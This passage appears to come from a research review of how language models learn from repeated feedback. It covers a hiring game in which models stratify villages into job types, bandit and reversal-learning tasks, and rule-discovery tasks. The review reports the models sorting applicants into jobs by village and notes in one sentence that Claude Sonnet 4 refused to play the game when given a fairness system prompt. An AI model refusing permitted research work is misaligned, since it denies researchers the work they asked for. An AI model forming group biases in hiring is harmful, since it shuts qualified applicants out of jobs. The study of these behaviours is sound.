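BGD = E_r[ E_g1,g2[ JSD(p_g1,r ‖ p_g2,r) ] ]

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The *group assignment stochasticity index* applies it to the same village in different runs:

GASI = E_g[ E_r1,r2[ JSD(p_g,r1 ‖ p_g,r2) ] ]

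A low GASI means a village gets the same kinds of jobs in every run, which would suggest that the model associated the village's name with those jobs from the start. A high GASI means a village gets different kinds of jobs from run to run.

### How strongly the models stratified

The table gives the stratification index (SI) for several kinds of decision-maker. The last column converts it to 2^(2 − SI), the number of equally common job types that would give a village the same entropy.

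| Who did the hiring | Stratification index | Equivalent number of job types per village |
|---|---|---|
| Random hiring | 0.25 | 3.4 |
| People | 0.84 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning first | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| Frontier models, mean | 1.39 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 1.1 |

Random hiring doesn't score 0, because a village gets only about ten jobs in a run and ten random jobs rarely divide evenly among four types. People hired each village for the equivalent of about two job types, and the frontier models for about one and a half. The only frontier model close to the human level was Qwen 2.5 72B when it reasoned first, and its confidence interval, 0.72 to 1.05, includes the human score. Between-group divergence gives the same ranking, at 0.29 for random hiring, 0.56 for people and 0.69 for the frontier models.

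In every family, newer and larger models stratified significantly more. Claude Sonnet 4's index was over eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Results on BBQ, which tests whether models rely on familiar stereotypes when they answer a single question, show the opposite trend, and models with better BBQ scores tended to stratify more in the hiring game. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw more precise inferences from past results, so they favour a successful village sooner.

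The index misses some kinds of unfairness. If each job type comes up equally often, it equals the mutual information between village and job type, which is how much an applicant's village reveals about the job they were hired for. An agent that gave every job to Tufas would score 0 even though it shut out the other three villages. Claude 3 Haiku's index must have been below 0.23, slightly less than random hiring would give. It may have rotated evenly among the villages or hired the same one nearly every time, and the index alone can't distinguish the two. Part of the trend could therefore be a change in the kind of bias.

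### Whether each run produces its own bias

The average GASI was 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly learned their biases during each run. If so, the models' favourites differ from run to run, and an audit that pools many runs could miss the bias.

That conclusion fits most of the models better than it fits Claude Sonnet 4. If a model gave each village a single job type and chose the pairing at random in each run, any two runs would agree about a village a quarter of the time, and GASI would be about 0.75. Claude Sonnet 4 stratified almost completely when it answered directly, but its GASI was only 0.30, so it must often have given the same villages the same jobs across runs. When the researchers replaced the villages with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used jobs stereotypically associated with those groups, GPT-4o and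 Gemini 2.5 Flash had GASI values between 0.14 and 0.30. The researchers attribute those low values to stereotypes the models already held, but Claude Sonnet 4 was about as consistent with villages that were new to it.

To check for associations that existed before any feedback, the researchers also gave five models single vacancies, 20 times for each of the 20 jobs, and calculated one index from all 400 choices. The results ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. With 400 choices divided about equally among the villages, chance alone would give an index of only about 0.02. The researchers instead compared the results with 0.25, the index for random hiring over 40 hires, and concluded that the models started without any systematic associations. But Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 when it answered directly, and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.19, so both probably had weak leanings from the start. One possible reason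 is that the instructions list the four villages and the four types of job in a fixed order, so a model could match the first village with the first type of job, and so on.

These initial leanings are much weaker than the stratification at the end of the game, so the evidence supports the conclusion that most models formed their biases largely from results within the run. For Claude Sonnet 4, the evidence suggests that the game amplified a small initial leaning.

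### Why reward can't correct the bias

An agent that gives all the doctors' posts to Tufas and all the janitors' posts to Wekis can expect 0.9 × 40 = 36 successes, because each of its 40 hires has a 90 per cent chance of success. An agent that rotates among the villages or draws lots can also expect 36. Chance moves the total up or down by about two in a typical run, but no policy does better than any other on average.

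The stratifying agent's regret is therefore zero, and its score will never reveal a problem, however long it plays. A developer who compares agents by their success rate, or trains them to raise it, won't see a problem either, because fair and stratified hiring score equally well. If the agent believes that only half of Weki doctors would succeed, it is badly wrong, but the error doesn't lower its score. By the standards of bandit theory, this agent is a success. Slivkins and colleagues describe decoys, false beliefs that trap a greedy learner, but even a decoy has to lead the learner to an inferior option, and here no option is inferior. Stratified hiring harms the Weki applicants who would have made good doctors, but the agent's reward doesn't reflect that harm.

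In another version of the game, the differences were real but small. Each village had a 90 per cent success rate in one type of job, and 85, 80 and 75 per cent in the other three. Perfect matching would produce 36 successes on average and random hiring 33. A random hirer's total typically varies by more than two from game to game, so it is hard to tell from a single game how good the matching was.

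### What changed the allocations

Wu and colleagues tried many changes to the models, the task and the instructions. *Chain-of-thought prompting*, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, lowered stratification in most frontier models, though often by too little to rule out chance. All of them still stratified far more than random hiring would. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also stratified strongly, at 1.11 and 1.42, when they worked as agents in ReAct, a common framework in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

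More randomness didn't help much either. A model's *temperature* controls how often it picks answers other than its most probable one. The researchers raised it to 1.5 for four models that answered directly. Only Qwen 2.5 72B stratified significantly less, and its score of 0.91 was still above the human average. The effect can be weak when one answer is much more probable than the others. If a model gives Tufa a probability of 99 per cent and one rival 1 per cent at a temperature of 1, it still picks Tufa more than 95 per cent of the time at 1.5. When models reasoned first, temperatures of 1.2 and 1.5 turned their text into gibberish within ten rounds.

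The effect also doesn't depend on the points or on the story about jobs. In one variant, models assigned refugees from four small indigenous peoples to Canadian cities, and in another they sent conscripts to military camps. The instructions offered no points. Stratification averaged 1.13 by region for the refugees and 1.26 by branch of the military for the conscripts.

Lowering everyone's success rate to 10 per cent made more difference. Llama 4 Maverick's index was 1.23 when it answered directly but only 0.31 when it reasoned first. GPT-4o answering directly and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning first both fell below the level of random hiring, but all the other combinations stayed above it. Fair hiring earns no extra reward here either, since every policy averages four successes in 40 rounds. But most first hires fail, and a failure gives the agent a reason to try someone else, which it seldom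 has when 90 per cent of hires succeed.

Real jobs differ in difficulty, so the researchers also asked GPT-4o what share of the population could succeed in each one. They then used its estimates, which ranged from 6 to 87 per cent, as the success rates for all four villages. GPT-4o had been the fairest model when every job had a 10 per cent success rate, but with these varied rates its index was 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first. The improvement seen with a uniformly low rate therefore seems unlikely to carry over fully to a realistic mix of jobs.

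Information about individual applicants helped too, depending on its relevance. In the refugee task, stating each person's age lowered the index by 0.43 on average, education by 0.59, and both together by 0.70. Stating hair colour or the shape of a tattoo, which have little to do with settling in a new city, lowered it by 0.25 and 0.44 respectively, and stating both lowered it by 0.42. With age and education stated, most models came close to random assignment, but Gemini and Claude stayed at around 0.7. When people's education is stated, a model can attribute some failed placements to it, which leaves less reason to attribute results to ethnic group. But the index only measures stratification by ethnic group, so it would not detect a model that started sending graduates to one region and everyone else to another.

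General appeals to fairness each reduced stratification in some models, but none reduced it nearly as much as rewarding variety. The researchers told models to try to be fair, described the town as one that values diversity, or added a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the task) saying that the model values equality and fairness. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play when given the system prompt.

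### How the diversity bonus works

The most effective change was to have the mayor pay a bonus for variety. It is worth

1/(1 + n),

where n is the number of people from the same village that the agent has already hired for that type of job. The first Tufa hired for a job like doctor has n = 0 and brings a bonus of 1, as much as a successful hire. The tenth has n = 9 and brings only 0.1. At a 90 per cent success rate, that tenth Tufa is worth 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 on average, while a first Weki would be worth 0.9 + 1 = 1.9.

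The bonus also means that an agent earns less if it stratifies. Over ten vacancies of one type, it collects about 2.9 in bonuses if it hires only Tufas and about 6.7 if it spreads the posts as evenly as possible over the four villages. It can expect nine successes either way.

With this bonus, almost every combination of model and prompt scored lower on the index than both random hiring and people who played for the same bonus. Gemini was the exception and remained biased. An agent can score lower than random hiring by deliberately rotating among the villages, which spreads jobs more evenly than chance would.

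The bonus can do harm when groups really differ. When Wu and colleagues tested it with villages that were each suited to a different type of job, it lowered the success rate by penalizing correct matches. This matters less in longer tasks. Suppose one village's success rate in some job is 15 percentage points lower than another's, and the agent has estimated this gap correctly. After six hires from the weaker village, the bonus for a seventh is 1/7, or about 0.14, which is less than the gap of 0.15. So the agent would hire from that village at most six times for that type of job. Those six hires could fill most of the ten vacancies in a 40-round game, but only a small share of the vacancies in a thousand-round game.

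### Whether the hiring shows a false belief

The human studies measured what players thought of each group. In the version with equal success rates, Wu and colleagues recorded only whom the models hired. They did not ask the models to rate the villages or estimate their success rates, so readers can only infer any false belief from the hiring choices.

That inference is difficult, because an agent could reasonably keep hiring Tufa doctors without thinking less of the others. Suppose the first one succeeds and the agent expects Tufas to go on succeeding 90 per cent of the time. Even a village whose doctors never failed would add only 0.1 successes per vacancy, or less than one over the nine that remain. The agent therefore has no reason to switch, whether it thinks the other villages are equally good or worse. The instructions also encourage players to look for differences, because players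 read that jobs may require different kinds of skills and learn nothing about an applicant except their village. People read much the same instructions, so this doesn't explain why models stratified more, but it may explain part of the stratification in both.

Some of the evidence points to more than habit. The models spread their hires more evenly when most hires failed, so they were responding to results. They also relied less on ethnic group when they had a better way to explain the outcomes. Tech Brew describes a model that stopped hiring doctors from one group after learning that a doctor it had hired from that group had done badly. It gave the group's members jobs as janitors instead, which looks like a hasty conclusion about the whole group.

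In the version with unequal success rates, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash after the last round which village was most likely to succeed in a given job. The models named the best of the four villages 26.3 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the worst 23.3 per cent of the time. In games that the models knew in advance would last 80 rounds, they named the best village 26.2 per cent of the time.

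The task was hard, though. A 40-round game has about ten vacancies for each type of job, or two or three per village if the agent divides them evenly. If that agent then named the village with the best record, breaking ties at random, it would be right only about a third of the time, or about 39 per cent of the time with 80 rounds. It would need several hundred hires from each village to distinguish a 90 per cent success rate from an 85 per cent one with any confidence. So in the shorter game the models did only slightly worse than an agent that explored thoroughly. The longer game is stronger evidence of too little exploration, because the models had twice as many rounds and learned no more. The models also had to name one village, so it's unclear from their answers whether they had formed a confident false belief or were guessing.

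Nobody has tested whether stratified hiring would become fair over 400 rounds. A greedy learner would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of returning to a village that failed on its first trial. A language model might occasionally try other villages and gradually correct its beliefs, but correct beliefs would not make its hiring fair, because an agent that knows all four villages are equal can expect 360 successes from 400 hires however it distributes the jobs.

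The diversity bonus, by contrast, can make hiring fair without correcting the belief. Suppose an agent expects Tufas to succeed 90 per cent of the time and is certain that Wekis always fail. After nine Tufa hires for one type of job, it would expect 1.0 from a first Weki (0 + 1) and the same from a tenth Tufa (0.9 + 0.1). If it gave Wekis any chance of success, it would hire the Weki. An agent can therefore distribute jobs evenly under the bonus and still have a very low opinion of some villages.

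But the bonus also gives the agent the evidence it was missing, because it sees how its Weki hires do. This seems to change people's opinions. In a second study with 807 participants, Bai and colleagues tried a similar bonus, lower success rates, and travel restrictions that made two groups at a time unavailable for most of the game. All three led people to distribute jobs more evenly and to rate the groups as more alike, although the effect on ratings was weaker. Wu and colleagues didn't measure the models' opinions after the bonus. To test whether they changed, one could withdraw the bonus after 40 rounds, ask the model for each village's success rate, and see whom it hires next.

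## Repeated choices between two options

In the hiring game with equal success rates, an agent lost nothing by favouring one village, so the game could not show whether a model would give up a choice that no longer brought rewards. Researchers can test this with simpler tasks that have two options, by making one option better, swapping which one is better partway through, and estimating how far each result shifts a model's next choice. Researchers had given language models tasks like these by 2023. Krishnamurthy and colleagues focused on exploration in 2024, and later studies have compared newer models with people.

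### Two planets with fixed odds

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) cast DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 as space explorers. In each of 100 rounds, the model read a list of all its earlier trips and chose planet X or planet Y by replying with a single letter, so it could not reason in writing. Each trip yielded either 100 gold coins or nothing. The researchers ran every condition 200 times.

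In one version, each planet had gold 25 per cent of the time. The researchers called a run stubborn if the model made at least 80 per cent of its trips to the same planet. At a temperature of 0, where a model always gives its most probable answer, 97 per cent of DeepSeek's runs were stubborn, as were 95 per cent of Gemini-2.5's and 90 per cent of GPT-4.1's. After finding nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets only 3 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 switched 9 per cent of the time.

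Averaging over many runs hides this. In one setting, DeepSeek made half its trips to each planet overall, but the share that went to X had a standard deviation of 0.45 across runs. The standard deviation would have been 0.5 if half the runs had gone only to X and the other half only to Y. It was 0.18 for people in an earlier experiment.

Staying on one planet didn't lower the models' expected finds, because every mix of the two planets yields 25 finds on average. Still, greedy choice alone doesn't easily explain why they stayed. The greedy learner in the earlier worked example starts with a uniform prior, so it expects to find gold on an untried planet half the time. One failure on X lowers its estimate for X to 1/3, so it would switch to Y immediately. A model that expected gold to be rare could reasonably stay after a failure, but these models stayed after nearly every failure.

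In the other version, X had gold 75 per cent of the time and Y 25 per cent. The models did very well. At a temperature of 0 they chose X 95 to 98 per cent of the time, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 74 finds, one fewer than it would have made by always choosing X. But the models nearly always tried X first in both versions, and here X happened to be the better planet, so the result doesn't show how they would have recovered from a bad start.

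Raising the temperature to 2 made Gemini-2.5 switch after 51 per cent of its failures, but also after 32 per cent of its successes. Its average fell to 50 finds, the number expected from tossing a coin.

### How far one result moves a choice

To describe this behaviour more precisely, Wang and colleagues fitted a standard account of learning from psychology. It has two parts. The *Rescorla–Wagner rule* keeps a value V for each option and, after each round, moves the chosen option's value part of the way towards the reward r:

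V_new = V_old + A × (r − V_old)

The learning rate A lies between 0 and 1. At 1, only the latest result counts, and near 0 the value hardly moves. The value of the other option stays the same. The *softmax rule* then turns the two values into a probability of choosing X:

P(X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ × [V(X) − V(Y)]))

If τ, the inverse temperature, is 0, the choice is a coin toss. As τ grows, the rule approaches greedy choice.

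Suppose A is 0.25, τ is 5, X has a value of 0.75 and Y has a value of 0. The learner chooses X with a probability of 97.7 per cent. If it chooses X and gets no reward, r is 0 and X's value becomes 0.75 + 0.25 × (0 − 0.75) = 0.5625. The probability of choosing X again is still 94.3 per cent. Y's value stays at 0, whatever reward Y would have given.

The fitted learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22 for the equal planets and between 0.17 and 0.33 for the unequal ones. The inverse temperature was almost exactly 5 in nearly every condition. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, so early luck determines which planet they choose and later results change little.

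These estimates need some care, because the researchers capped the inverse temperature at 5. Even at this limit, the fitted rule switches planets far more often than the models did. If a find counts as 1, the learned value of a planet that pays a quarter of the time hovers around 0.25. Against a planet with a value of 0, softmax then chooses it with a probability of about 78 per cent, so the learner would switch more than a fifth of the time. Either the models' choices depend on value more sharply than the limit allows, or something other than value makes them repeat a choice, such as a transcript that lists the same letter over and over. We can't determine which from the choices alone, so we can't infer how bad the models believed the other planet to be.

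### When the better planet changes

In a second study, *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) first gave the model good reason to favour one planet, then stopped rewarding that choice. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a model can unlearn a belief through its own further results.

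Each trip now won or lost 100 coins. The chances of a win on the two planets were 80 and 20 per cent, 50 and 50, or 20 and 80. The game switched to another of these three states once at least seven of the model's last ten choices had gone to the better planet, or after 16 rounds if that had not happened. In the 50–50 state, the rule instead counted choices of the planet that had previously been worse. The states came in a set order under the fixed schedule and in a random order under the random schedule. The instructions warned that the better planet might change several times. Each model played 200 runs of 250 rounds under each schedule. The figures for people come from earlier research, so they are only a rough benchmark.

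| Player | Schedule | Switched after a loss | Rounds spent on the old favourite after a change | Regret per change, in coins | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
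| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
| People | – | 49.5% | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

The models had enough evidence to leave sooner than they did. The two planets' chances of winning always add up to 100 per cent, so a loss on one is also evidence for the other. The models didn't know the exact figures, but the warning about changes suggested this structure. A loss is four times as likely on a planet that wins 20 per cent of the time as on one that wins 80 per cent of the time. Each loss therefore multiplies the odds of a full reversal by four, and each win divides them by four. Under the fixed schedule, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 took about seven rounds to leave. Even a fairly lucky seven rounds on a planet that has turned bad, with five losses and two wins, favour a reversal by 4³, or 64 to 1.

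Some patience is reasonable, because even the good planet loses one time in five. But a player who has noticed that the planets swap every ten or fifteen rounds should conclude after two losses in a row that they have probably swapped again. The models gave too little weight to the evidence against their belief.

DeepSeek-V3.2 was much slower to switch. Under the fixed schedule, it stayed with its old favourite for nearly 20 rounds on average, even though no state lasted longer than 16. It won 84 of 250 rounds. Tossing a coin would win 125 on average, so DeepSeek-V3.2 must have chosen the worse planet far more often than the better one. Switching late can cause this, because the other planet may be about to turn bad by the time the model switches to it.

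### Why the score hides rigidity

Under the random schedule, Gemini-3-Flash won about as often as people did (136 times versus 137). But people switched after losses more than twice as often as the model, and they left their old favourite in three rounds, while the model took ten.

One reason is that switching too soon also loses wins. A person who switches planets after half of all losses will often leave the better one, and each round away from it means an average of 0.6 fewer wins. The person can lose about as many wins this way as the model does by switching too late.

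The game's rules also put fast learners at a disadvantage. Seven correct choices trigger the next change, so a player who finds the better planet quickly faces that change sooner, while a slow player may get the full 16 rounds first. Scores also have little room to differ, since a player who chooses at random wins 125 times on average and even one who always knew the state would win only about 160 to 175 times.

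Wang and colleagues also report that the random schedule made all three models persist longer but lowered their regret. The way they measure persistence may explain part of this result. After a change, they measure how long a model stays with the planet that was better the last time the two differed. Under the fixed schedule, that planet is always the wrong choice. Under the random schedule, the game can go from 80–20 to 50–50 and back to 80–20, so a model that stays with the first planet is right, but the study would still count this as persistence. This should happen in about a quarter of cases, so the fixed schedule gives the cleaner measure.

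### Learning more from gains than from losses

For the reversal games, Wang and colleagues fitted one learning rate for wins and another for losses. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, so a planet that wins 80 per cent of the time is worth 0.6 on average. Suppose a player values the planet at 0.6 and then loses. The prediction error is −1 − 0.6 = −1.6. People's fitted rate for losses was 0.755, which lowers the value to about −0.6. Under the fixed schedule, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate was 0.42 for wins but 0.026 for losses, which lowers the value only to 0.56.

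Gemini-3-Flash's learning rates for wins and losses were almost equal, at about 0.25. This suggests that it learns from losses but then chooses too deterministically, with an inverse temperature of 7.4, compared with 1.3 for people. However, when the researchers fitted the same choices with a version in which a win on one planet also lowers the value of the other, the rates were 0.37 for wins and 0.14 for losses. The diagnosis for Gemini-3-Flash therefore depends on which version one fits. DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly learns from losses under either version.

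An older model showed an equally lopsided pattern. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3 choose between slot machines. Its fitted learning rate was 0.87 when a result was better than expected and 0.10 when it was worse. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a learner with these rates will, in the long run, value a machine that pays with probability p at an average of

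0.87p / (0.87p + 0.10(1 − p)).

For a machine that pays one time in four, this comes to 0.74. If the learner tried a better machine once and it didn't pay, the learner's estimate for it would fall from a starting value of 0.5 to 0.45 and stay there. The learner would then prefer the worse machine even after hundreds of plays, because it overrates the machine it keeps playing. A greedy learner with accurate averages would discover that kind of error.

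When Schubert and colleagues also showed Claude v1.3 what the other machine would have paid, the pattern reversed for that machine, and the model learned more from its losses than from its wins. For both machines, the model learned more from results that supported its choice. When the task dictated the choice, it learned about equally from wins and losses. A model that learns this way may discount good results from an option it has rejected, so feedback on rejected options might help it less than it helped the BeanFest players. The feedback did still help, as regret in the final round fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

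Fitted rates like these can be misleading. A model that simply tends to repeat its last choice will often choose the same option again after a loss, and if the fitted rule has no term for repetition, this may show up as a low learning rate for losses.

### Choosing which peer to trust

Choi and colleagues gave the models more help in a task where agents handed arithmetic questions to one of two peers. Before each choice, they showed the model how often it had asked each peer, how many answers had been correct, and the resulting percentage. They also asked it to reason carefully and warned it that a peer with very few attempts might be underexplored. The models still locked in, often on the worse peer, so a lack of room to reason or of a clear tally can't fully explain lock-in.

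When the two peers are right 60 and 50 per cent of the time, the worse one would come out ahead about a fifth of the time even if an agent divided its fifty questions evenly between them. But with a wider gap, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still often gave nearly all its questions to the worse peer, which was right 10 per cent of the time while the other was right 50 per cent. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models, but much less steadily than UCB1, an algorithm that adds a bonus for options with few results.

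A further test with Qwen2.5-7B separated choosing a strategy from carrying it out. The peers were right 60 and 40 per cent of the time, and the researchers counted a run as locked in on the worse peer if the model chose that peer in most of the last ten rounds. With the ordinary prompt this happened in half the runs, which is no better than chance. The share fell to 23.3 per cent when the prompt contained the UCB1 formula, and to zero when a calculator supplied the finished scores and the model only had to choose. The model could therefore follow a clear instruction to explore, even away from the peer it favoured, but it failed to work out for itself when to do so. A larger model might manage the arithmetic from the formula alone, but that would not show whether it would think of exploring without the formula.

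### Tasks in which models adapt well

Language models look far more flexible in other experiments. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three psychological tests. In one of them, the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay more per card but have occasional penalties large enough to make those decks worse in the long run. All five models avoided these decks better than people did, and four performed nearly as well as standard bandit algorithms.

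This is real skill, but the bad decks look good at first, so learners typically overrate them early on. Further draws from those decks correct that error, whereas a greedy learner that underrates an option stops choosing it and so never corrects its estimate.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Task is more like a reversal. Players match cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule is in force, and the rule changes without notice after eight correct answers in a row. Four of the five models beat people, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, equalled them. Most of the other four models' mistakes came from continuing to use the old rule, whereas people made more mistakes of other kinds. That isn't necessarily a sign of rigidity, because even a perfect player makes one such mistake each time the rule changes.

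In card sorting, one "incorrect" proves that the player has used the wrong rule. The feedback in Wang and colleagues' planet task never gave such proof. Zeng and Wang (2026) also used reliable feedback in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, which tested a game with four nonsense words. For each word, the player answers "left" or "right" and earns money if correct. From time to time, all four correct answers flip at once. A player who understands this can get the other three words right after just one error.

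In some sessions the models did this, answering about 80 per cent of the next trials correctly after a single error. People in the corresponding sessions exceeded 90 per cent. Zeng and Wang selected these sessions by performance on those same trials, so the figures cover only successful sessions. Among the untrained open models in one comparison, only 16 per cent of sessions qualified. The share was higher for larger models and for commercial ones such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and highest for people. A model can thus drop a whole set of beliefs after one contrary result, if it has learned that they are all right or all wrong together and the feedback is reliable.

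Models can also react too strongly to their latest result. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash a choice between a sure 0 and a gamble that paid +1 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise. After a loss of 10, the models usually avoided the gamble for one round and then returned to it. Over several such tasks, between 78 and 91 per cent of the models' choices matched the option that had done better in the previous round, compared with 67 per cent of people's.

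These models saw both payoffs in every round, so they could not get locked into one option for lack of evidence about the other. The experiment shows that models switch readily when the text they are given reports that the other option just did better. But switching did not correct their choices overall, because they still took the gamble at least 74 per cent of the time, although it loses money on average.

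### Being able to explore and choosing to

These studies disagree largely because they gave models different reasons to try other options. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) varied those reasons directly. Its three options paid fixed amounts, for example 75, 50 and 25, so trying each one once would reveal the best. When the options had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite explored about as well as UCB1, but OLMo-3.1-32B often didn't.

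The researchers then named the worst option "Highest" and the best one "Lowest". Qwen3-32B lost between 71 and 90 per cent of the reward it could have lost, compared with about 15 per cent for UCB1. It could explore, but the name led it to favour the worst option, and a payoff of 25 did not indicate that the name was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was mostly not misled, though in a harder task about recommending clothes, misleading names raised its loss to 56 per cent.

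Subtracting 100 from every payoff makes all the payoffs negative but leaves the differences between the options unchanged. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B explored much more after this change, while the effect on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was mostly weak. Austin and colleagues ran only ten games per condition, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but their direction agrees with the hiring game, where models spread their choices more when most hires failed. A result that looks like a success seems to discourage exploration even if the model doesn't know how much better the alternatives might be.

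Reasoning before answering improves some abilities more than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, distinguished random exploration from directed exploration, picking an option because one is unsure about it. Reasoning brought the models' directed exploration up to human levels when there were two stable options, but the models still fell short of people when there were four options whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds.

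Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, measured how well people and language models gather evidence separately from how well they use it. One of four buttons showed red 90 per cent of the time and the other three 50 per cent. After pressing buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, the player had to name the odd one out. The researchers calculated how well an ideal reasoner would have done with the evidence each player had gathered. If the player scored lower than the ideal reasoner, the player had failed to use the evidence well. If the ideal reasoner scored lower than a near-optimal player, the player had failed to gather the right evidence. Extended reasoning greatly reduced failures to use evidence but only modestly reduced failures to gather it. Some models drew better conclusions than people did, but the top quarter of people remained clearly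 better at deciding which button to press. If this holds more widely, reasoning will help a model that discounts contrary evidence more than one that never collects it.

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) gave five models 60 noisy measurements each in a simulated laboratory. The models could use each measurement to test a new protein variant or retest a known one. Simple scripted strategies did well on an artificial set of variants by using 24 to 38 per cent of their measurements for repeats. Claude Opus 4.7 used 75 per cent, DeepSeek V3.1 91 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 94 per cent. Even when the researchers removed the noise, so that repeats gave no new information, these three models still used between half and nearly all of their measurements for repeats.

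The models repeated variants partly because they had trouble proposing workable new ones. Most variants don't work, and the laboratory rejected most of the new ones these models proposed. A clearer summary of past results barely changed their behaviour, but a list of untried variants reduced repetition in all three. Without the list, Gemini 2.5 Flash tested an average of only 3.9 different variants on data from a real protein, and DeepSeek V3.1 tested only 2.4. With it, both closed most of the gap to a simple scripted strategy. A model may therefore stay with a familiar option because it can't produce a workable alternative. The two-planet games can't test for this because they always name both planets.

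OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was more balanced. Repeats made up 44 per cent of its measurements on the artificial set and 19 per cent on that protein, where its final choice was at least as good as those of the scripted strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and repeated too few measurements. Only 14 per cent of its measurements on the artificial set were repeats, and it often chose a winner that it had measured once, so telling it to explore more would probably have made its choices worse.

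## Guessing a hidden rule by trying examples

A rule-discovery task has no penalty for testing an example, whatever the answer, whereas in most of the tasks so far, checking a neglected option could reduce the agent's reward. In the best-known version, from 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a rule. They tried to find the rule by proposing other triples, and Wason told them whether each one fit.

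Suppose a player guesses "even numbers rising by two" and tries 8-10-12, then 20-22-24, then 50-52-54. Each gets a yes, because Wason's rule was "any rising numbers". Every triple that fits the guess also fits that rule, so the player could continue forever without getting a no. Trying 2-4-7 would refute the guess, because that triple doesn't fit it but still gets a yes. Trying 1-3-5 would also refute the guess, but it wouldn't rule out "rising by two".

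The guess is sensible. Only about one in 3,400 rising triples of numbers from 1 to 100 consists of consecutive even numbers, so 2-4-6 would be a strange coincidence if someone had drawn it at random. The player's own triples don't provide this kind of evidence, because the player picked them to fit the guess. Like a decoy in a bandit problem, the guess correctly predicts the result of every triple the player tries because of it.

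*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of Wason's 29 participants named the right rule at their first attempt, and 21 found it eventually. Those six had averaged 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that fit it, while the other 23 had averaged 0.24.

### When it makes sense to test what you expect to work

Many psychologists took Wason's result as proof of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for support rather than refutation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, disagreed. They called the players' habit a *positive test strategy*, meaning that people try cases in which they expect a yes. Such a test can refute a guess perfectly well if the answer might be no. Whether it might be depends on how the guess relates to the true rule, as their examples for the guess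 "rising by two" show:

| True rule | How the guess relates to it | Can a triple that fits the guess refute it? | Can a triple that breaks the guess refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rising numbers | Too narrow | No | Yes: 2-4-7 gets a yes |
| Three even numbers | Partly overlapping | Yes: 1-3-5 gets a no | Yes: 4-6-2 gets a yes |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | Yes: 1-3-5 gets a no | No |

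Wason designed his task to put people in the first row. In other tasks, positive tests are often the better choice, particularly when the target is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 machines have a fault, and an engineer's rule picks out 100 machines, of which 50 have it. Inspecting a machine that the rule picks out has a 50 per cent chance of showing that the rule is wrong, compared with about 1 in 200 for one of the other 9,900.

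Positive testing, or trying examples that fit the guess, fails when the guess covers only part of what the true rule covers. Every test then gets a yes, so the player can't tell that the guess is too narrow. For example, if everyone makes a good doctor, the belief that only Tufas do is too narrow, but hiring another Tufa is a positive test and can't reveal the mistake.

Wason's player would quickly discover the mistake by testing random triples. About one in six random triples of numbers from 1 to 100 is in rising order, and nearly all of those would refute the guess "even numbers rising by two". But if the true rule were "rising by two", only about one random triple in 21,000 would refute the guess. The player would do much better to deliberately change one feature of the guess and try 1-3-5.

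### How language models test their guesses

Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of the task to eight models. They ran three of them, from the Qwen3 family, both with and without reasoning, making eleven set-ups. Each game began with a triple that fit four rules, including the hidden one. For example, 79-43-31 consists of primes, contains a prime, never rises and is all positive. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated a guess and tested a triple. It learned whether each triple fit the hidden rule but not whether its guess was right, and it succeeded if it stated the hidden rule at any point. Each set-up played 80 games.

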